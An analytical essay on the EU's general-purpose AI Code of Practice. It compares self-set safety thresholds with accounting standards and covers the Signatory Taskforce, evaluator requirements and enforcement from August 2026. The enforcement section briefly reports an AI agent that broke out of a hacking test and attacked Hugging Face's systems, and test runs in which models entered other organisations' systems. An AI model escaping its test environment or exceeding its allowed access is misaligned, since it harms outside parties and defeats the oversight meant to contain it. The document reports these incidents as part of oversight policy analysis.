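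Lenders decide for themselves whether 272.3 is too much debt. A cautious bank might refuse to lend to a company that owes more than 250, and a bolder bank might allow 300. Banks often set different limits, and nobody minds, because each bank risks its own money and applies its limit to every borrower. Under the Code, A and B each set the limit for their own models, as if borrowers set their own debt limits, although much of the harm from a bad choice would fall on other people.

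### Defences of the wording

Some of the chairs' reasons for leaving so much to providers are good. The chairs wrote in the recitals that the best methods of making these models safe remain "an evolving challenge", and that the science does not yet permit a complete assessment of some risks. If they had fixed a limit of 50% on one set of tasks in 2025, and the set had turned out to measure the wrong skill, every signatory would have been using a bad test with official approval.

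People who want more auditing accept that measurement is immature. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of developers' safety claims, with four levels of assurance. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels impossible at present. For most advanced AI, they recommend starting at the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice. Three of the Code's drafters, Bengio, Anderljung and Reuel, are among the many listed authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim.

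Methods for measuring these risks are immature, which is a good argument against common limits but a weaker one against common reporting requirements. The chairs could have required every signatory to publish the same few facts about each of the four risks: which tasks it used and how many, the number of attempts, the tools, the score, the limit and the margin. A provider can report the limit it uses without knowing whether that limit is right. Providers already give most of these facts to the AI Office, and they could withhold the tasks themselves where publishing them would help attackers. If nobody can yet measure a risk well, a provider also has less reason to be confident that the risk is acceptable.

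Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, because otherwise they would only confirm the company's chosen approach. This would deal with the neutrality problem but might not improve comparability. One auditor could settle on 30% and another on 50%, and A might then hire the second, although Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. In accounting, a separate board writes the standards that audit firms apply, partly so that the choice of auditor makes less difference.

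Another defence is that fixed limits would date quickly, and one written into the Code in July 2025 could have been obsolete before the first fine was possible. The chairs cited the rapid pace of AI development as a reason for interpreting the chapter by its purpose, and they require providers to revise a Model Report when better test methods appear. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail.

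Accounting deals with change by separating the method from the numbers that go into it. For example, the method for valuing a lease stays the same when interest rates change. The Code could likewise have fixed the form of a safety claim and left the tasks and limits to a dated annex for the AI Office to revise. But each revision would have needed some consultation, and if the AI Office had skipped it to keep up with the technology, the companies could reasonably have complained about due process.

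The present text lets the AI Office follow one provider over time. If provider A raises its limit from 50% to 70%, it must record and explain the change. This check on consistency may be the most useful comparison the chapter supports.

Accounting also involves judgement, and companies' accounts are far less exact than a figure like 272.3 suggests. According to HKICPA, financial reports rest largely on "estimates, judgements and models rather than exact depictions", and some standards allow a choice of method. In the lease example, a rate of 7% instead of 5% lowers the liability to 262.4. If the contract lets the company stay for two more years and it expects to do so, under the rule it must count those years, and the liability at 5% rises to 432.9, which is 59% more.

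Disclosure makes such choices tolerable. If a company publishes its discount rate and the length of the lease, a reader can recalculate the liability at the rate another company used. According to aCOWtancy, disclosure at least lets readers know when companies use different methods. But a reader of two safety summaries may not see the limits at all, and no formula converts A's 50% into B's 30%.

Accounting has closer parallels to Commitment 4, such as the goodwill impairment test, which also depends heavily on managers' estimates. The Code's defenders are therefore right that accounting sometimes works this way. But Ramanna used goodwill as one of his cases in arguing that companies had captured the rule-making, so the comparison is weak support for the Code.

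The best defence is that the chairs wrote the chapter mainly for the AI Office, which receives the full reports. The IAASB notes that criteria for reporting to a regulator may not suit a wider group of readers. Staff at the AI Office could compare the reports from A and B, see that both models had solved 200 of the 500 tasks, and ask A why its limit was so much higher. They could also ask for more samples. Customers, insurers and the public could do none of this and would have to trust the AI Office.

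Even the AI Office would have trouble challenging A's 50% limit as too high, because the Code sets no figure to compare it with. It would have to argue that A had not justified the limit, and A could reply that the Code leaves that choice to the provider. To win the argument, the AI Office would probably need a benchmark of its own.

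## How the Code has been applied since August 2025

The Code leaves each provider to set its own limits, but safety claims could still become comparable if providers settle on similar limits or the AI Office runs the same tests on every model. By December 2026 the AI Office was working on its own facilities for testing models, and the Commission had told some providers how to arrange outside evaluations, though the public had gained much less from these steps.

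### What the public can compare

The AI Office receives the full Safety and Security Frameworks, the unredacted Model Reports and the reports of serious incidents. The public sees only what providers publish, which the Code allows to be just a summary. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, but they had promised to do so in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, before the Code existed.

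These frameworks are hard to compare even on a risk that they all cover, such as cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model reaches the limit if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's limit depends on what the model can do, and Google's on how much harm would follow. A model could cross OpenAI's limit and stay below Google's if, say, defenders were using equally good tools. It is hard to say which limit is stricter, since neither is a number, unlike the 50% and 30% limits of Providers A and B.

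According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use. The frameworks also vary substantially in scope and enforceability. Outside checks on whether companies follow them are still limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

The risks that the main AI developers track only partly match those in the Code. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) identifies three categories that these developers share: cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, in which models do the work of improving AI. Only cyber risk exactly matches one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Biological risk is one part of the Code's category for weapons of mass destruction. The Code has no separate entry for automated research, though a provider might assess it under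 loss of control. Harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess, is not among the three shared categories.

The same researchers cite a count by METR of what twelve published safety policies contained:

- Nine defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities.
- Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.
- Nine stated how often the company would test its models.
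- All twelve had some mechanism for accountability.

A count like this shows whether a company has a threshold but not how dangerous a model must be to cross it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes thresholds that all companies could share, because differences between companies may set off a race to the bottom. A year after the Code appeared, common limits were still a research proposal, and the researchers describe theirs as a method for comparing and auditing companies, not a set of final, validated limits.

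*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework gets 0% for not mentioning the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for sparse information, 50% for a moderate treatment and 75% for substantial detail. These scores are useful for finding gaps, but they mostly measure how fully a company has written something down. Two companies could both get 75% for explaining their cyber limits well, and the scores would not show that one company's limit was much higher.

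These scores also don't measure compliance with the Code. The researchers say in a footnote that their criteria resemble some of its provisions, and suggest that someone could adapt them to assess compliance. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' practices with the safety measures in the Code's third draft. It came out on 11 July 2025, a day after the chairs replaced that draft with the final text. There still seems to be no published score of signatories against the final Code.

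Companies can also describe their own compliance. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Daws (2026) reported this in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, two days before fines became possible. OpenAI's account may help a customer understand the company, but no rule would stop another provider from describing its compliance quite differently.

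### The Signatory Taskforce

The Signatory Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026, is the main forum for discussing what the Code's vague terms require. Signatories may choose to join, and most have. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce and must call a meeting at least once a year (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). Members exchange views on applying the Code and may comment on the AI Office's draft guidance. The Taskforce may also consult outsiders. The European Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum.

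By 17 July the Taskforce had met four times. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the fourth meeting, which dealt with three parts of the Code.

The AI Office discussed how information about a model's use after release could complement the tests providers run beforehand. Provider A's limit of 40% on a set of cyber tasks is based on a prediction about what criminals could do with the model. If A then finds hundreds of customers using the model for real break-ins, the AI Office has some evidence that the limit was too high. Such evidence might eventually help more than agreement on a test, but only if providers look for the same things and count them in the same way.

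Some companies have marginal-risk clauses, which reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a model that is just as dangerous. Suppose company B's Framework requires extra filters on any model that solves more than 30% of the cyber tasks, and B's model solves 40%. A rival then releases an unfiltered model that solves 45%. B could argue that criminals already have something better, so releasing its own model without filters would add almost no risk.

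The argument is reasonable for one company at a given time, but if every provider reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. It also makes companies' limits harder to compare, since a reader could infer little from B's published limit of 30% about what B will do at 40%. The AI Office told the Taskforce that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This is sensible, though people can disagree about what counts as "exceptional" or "appropriate".

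The German publication Digital Magazin reported that the AI Office also wants strict evidence and procedures from any company that relies on a clause, and that it had not yet presented a final method for judging these cases. The article mixes reporting with a good deal of commentary, so these details need some caution.

Signatories must tell the public which crawlers they use to collect training data and how these respond to a website's instructions not to copy it. They must also let rightsholders get automatic notice of changes. Campaigners complained in 2025 that the drafts were losing their commitments on crawlers, so how strictly the AI Office interprets the remaining ones matters to authors.

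### The Taskforce and the accountants' committee

The accounting equivalent is the IFRS Interpretations Committee. Anyone may send it a question about how to apply a standard, such as whether a gym should count a new member's joining fee as income immediately. If the committee thinks the standards already contain the answer, it publishes a tentative decision with its reasons and normally allows 60 days for comment. If the standards have a gap, it can propose a formal interpretation or refer the matter to the IASB.

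| | Signatory Taskforce | IFRS Interpretations Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies that signed the Code and chose to join | 14 individuals whom the IFRS trustees appoint, many from audit firms and companies |
| Chair | AI Office | An IASB member, who has no vote |
| Who can raise a question | Members and the AI Office | Anyone |
| Meetings | For members | Public, with published papers |
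| Record | A high-level summary, subject to commercial confidentiality | Recordings, staff papers and written reasons |
| Outside comment | The Taskforce may seek third parties' views | A comment period before each decision becomes final |
| Authority | Advice to the AI Office | Decisions that companies must in practice follow, unless the IASB objects; formal interpretations need the IASB's approval |

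The Taskforce is formally much the weaker body because it cannot make decisions. Its influence comes from its chair, the AI Office. When the AI Office tells members how it interprets a clause, they will probably act on it because the AI Office can fine them. Members can also argue against an interpretation before anyone else knows about it. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office published its report on the July meeting on 3 August, 17 days later. The IASB usually posts its papers before its meetings.

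The Taskforce resembles the provider workshops of 2024 and 2025 in that the companies discuss the text with the officials, while rights groups, publishers and independent evaluators read a summary. Meta is also outside the Taskforce, although it may have to measure itself against the Code.

The Taskforce has reason to keep some of its discussions private. A provider could hardly describe a weakness in its defences against theft at a webcast meeting, whereas an accounting question about joining fees exposes no secrets. Accountants from audit firms and companies hold many of the committee's seats and, like AI providers, have their own interests, but they sit as individuals and their arguments are on the record. The AI Office could still publish an anonymous version of each question the Taskforce discusses, with the answer and reasons, without revealing anything about a particular model.

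Werner notes that the Taskforce does not replace the AI Office's formal public consultations. The consultations are the better place to settle what a disputed word means, because a publisher or university can take part on the same terms as Google.

### Who may evaluate a model

The Code requires outside evaluators to be independent and "adequately qualified", but the chairs did not set a test for either. The AI Office began to fill this gap in June 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the requirements evaluators should meet.

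The call was open for nine days, from 12 to 21 June. The AI Office would choose applicants for their experience of evaluating these models or their record of influential work on the subject. It asked for less from members of its Network of Evaluators who already worked on the topic. These criteria are a good way to find people who understand testing, but they are also likely to produce a group made up largely of people who hope to be hired as evaluators. Those people may disagree with the public about how much income from one provider is too much.

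Less than three weeks before fines became possible, the AI Office was still asking who was qualified to carry out evaluations. A provider that wrongly claimed during the Code's first year that it could find no qualified evaluator would therefore have had a fairly good excuse.

### The study of Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter deals with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a study of what the commitment means, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study covers the commitment's three measures, on responsibilities, resources and a healthy attitude to risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the researchers saw the greatest need for clarification.

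Measure 8.1 requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. For example, one executive might own cyber risk and have to keep it within the limit, while someone else checks whether she has done so. The provider must describe the arrangement in its Framework.

The researchers used the ordinary methods of interpreting EU law. They considered the plain meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related laws, and the purpose of each rule. They also compared the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this they drew up priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

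The chairs left no basis for conclusions, so 15 months later researchers had to reconstruct the purpose of the rules from the text, although they could presumably have asked all thirteen drafters. An accountant would find this method slightly odd, because she would expect the basis for conclusions to explain a rule's purpose.

The checklist should still help auditors, because two who use it are more likely to agree on whether a company has divided up its responsibilities properly, as reliable criteria require. It will not help them judge whether the person who owns the cyber risk has set a sensible limit. A study is also not law, even when the Commission publishes it, and a provider may argue for another reading.

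### Enforcement from 2 August 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission relied largely on companies' goodwill. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model, but the Commission's spokesman could not say whether access would follow. Both companies had signed the Code. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public authority that had tested Mythos directly.

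On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The Commission's announcement listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. The Code's chairs had left fundamental rights to signatories' wider search for other risks. The announcement does not change the Code, but a signatory that never considered large-scale discrimination cannot count on the AI Office to overlook the omission.

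The AI Office also gained 38 staff, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a tool for reporting suspected breaches, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The powers took effect during a scandal that began in July, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Officials confirmed that both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later judged the voluntary information insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

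### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers in late August. Two lawyers' accounts give different dates, 29 August in Mondaq and 24 August in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The later date must be wrong. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests had gone out. That afternoon, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its new powers that week, which began on Monday the 24th. Mätzler has probably seen one of the letters, because his firm also represents providers before the AI Office.

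The accounts also differ on how many companies received questions. Euractiv and Mondaq reported that more than 30 had received them about copyright alone. In an October interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commissioner Virkkunen put the number at about ten for safety and about 20 for copyright. Borak reported "more than 30" for both subjects combined, which is probably right, since it roughly matches Virkkunen's figures.

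The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The safety requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them over the previous months. She later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests even though they had signed the Code.

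The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how providers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These questions suggest what the AI Office will accept as evidence. The Code requires evaluators to have "adequate" access, and a provider cannot show this just by naming the firm it hired. Adequate access can mean access to the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out these requirements alongside the outside testing of eight companies' models. The eight include Meta and three Chinese developers, so the indicator already measures companies against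 a Code they did not sign.

To answer the question about recommendations convincingly, a provider would need a dated record of each recommendation and how it responded. An auditor could check such a record, and the AI Office could compare the records of ten companies. Press accounts of the requests mention no question about why a company set its limit where it did, so the AI Office seems to have started with the parts of a safety claim that are easiest to verify.

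Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations, because these models had become harder to assess and the work needed expertise and enough time. The guidance may be the most important step towards comparability so far, since ten providers following the same instructions should produce more similar evidence. It came about six weeks after the planned date of the evaluators' workshop. It would help more if evaluators and the public could also read it.

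Mätzler reported that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which the Commission distinguishes from a request made by formal decision. According to Euractiv, a provider that does not answer can expect another request, and then a fine. The maximum fine, according to Mondaq, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and it also applies to inaccurate or misleading answers. In serious cases the AI Office can also restrict a model in the EU.

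The reach of these powers is disputed. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx reported that experts doubt whether the July incidents fall under the Act. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Both positions have some merit, since the exemption is meant to keep regulators from supervising laboratories, but a model that breaks into another company's systems is no longer only in the laboratory. As of October the Commission had found no breach.

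According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also working on secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. If the AI Office ran the same 500 cyber tasks on A's model and B's, with the same tools and number of attempts, the scores would be comparable, and it could tell how hard each company's own tests had been. It would still have to decide whether a score of 40% is too dangerous, and other people would benefit only if it published something.

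### The inquiry into energy data

The Member of the European Parliament who objected to the Code's exemptions on energy data complained about them to the Ombudswoman. The Ombudswoman opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

The European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to answer the member's points on energy and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity across the EU, as the member had proposed. She requested a first meeting by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

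In July 2026 legislators removed the power to give a code general validity, which made the last question largely pointless. The question about energy still matters. Article 53 provides for common measurement methods for only a few things, including energy use, so that figure should have been among the easiest to compare. A regulator cannot compare two providers' energy use if they may leave out the figure for different reasons.

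### How the Code can change

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, starting no later than the summer of 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It may update the text because of new technology, new risks or experience in applying the law. In the meantime, it can issue guidance on particular concepts, and it may propose a streamlined process for reviews.

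Streamlining would make sense for a list of test methods, which may go out of date within months. It would be worrying for anything more important, because the FAQ does not set out who would draft the changes, how long the public would have to comment or whether the AI Office would publish its reasons. When an accounting board reviews a standard after it takes effect, the public can formally report that companies are applying it differently. The AI Office could invite similar reports about the Code and check them against the Model Reports it already has.

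Some participants have said what they want from a review. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for more detailed guidance as research on evaluations and benchmarks progresses. It also calls for a better way of deciding which models carry systemic risk than the amount of computing power used in training, which it describes as an imprecise measure of danger.

Providers will also have to sign any new version. Some could decline, and for a time companies might be working from different texts. If the revision contained common limits or compulsory public reporting, the largest providers could again threaten not to sign. The AI Office would be in a stronger position than in 2025, because it can now demand the same information from companies that refuse.
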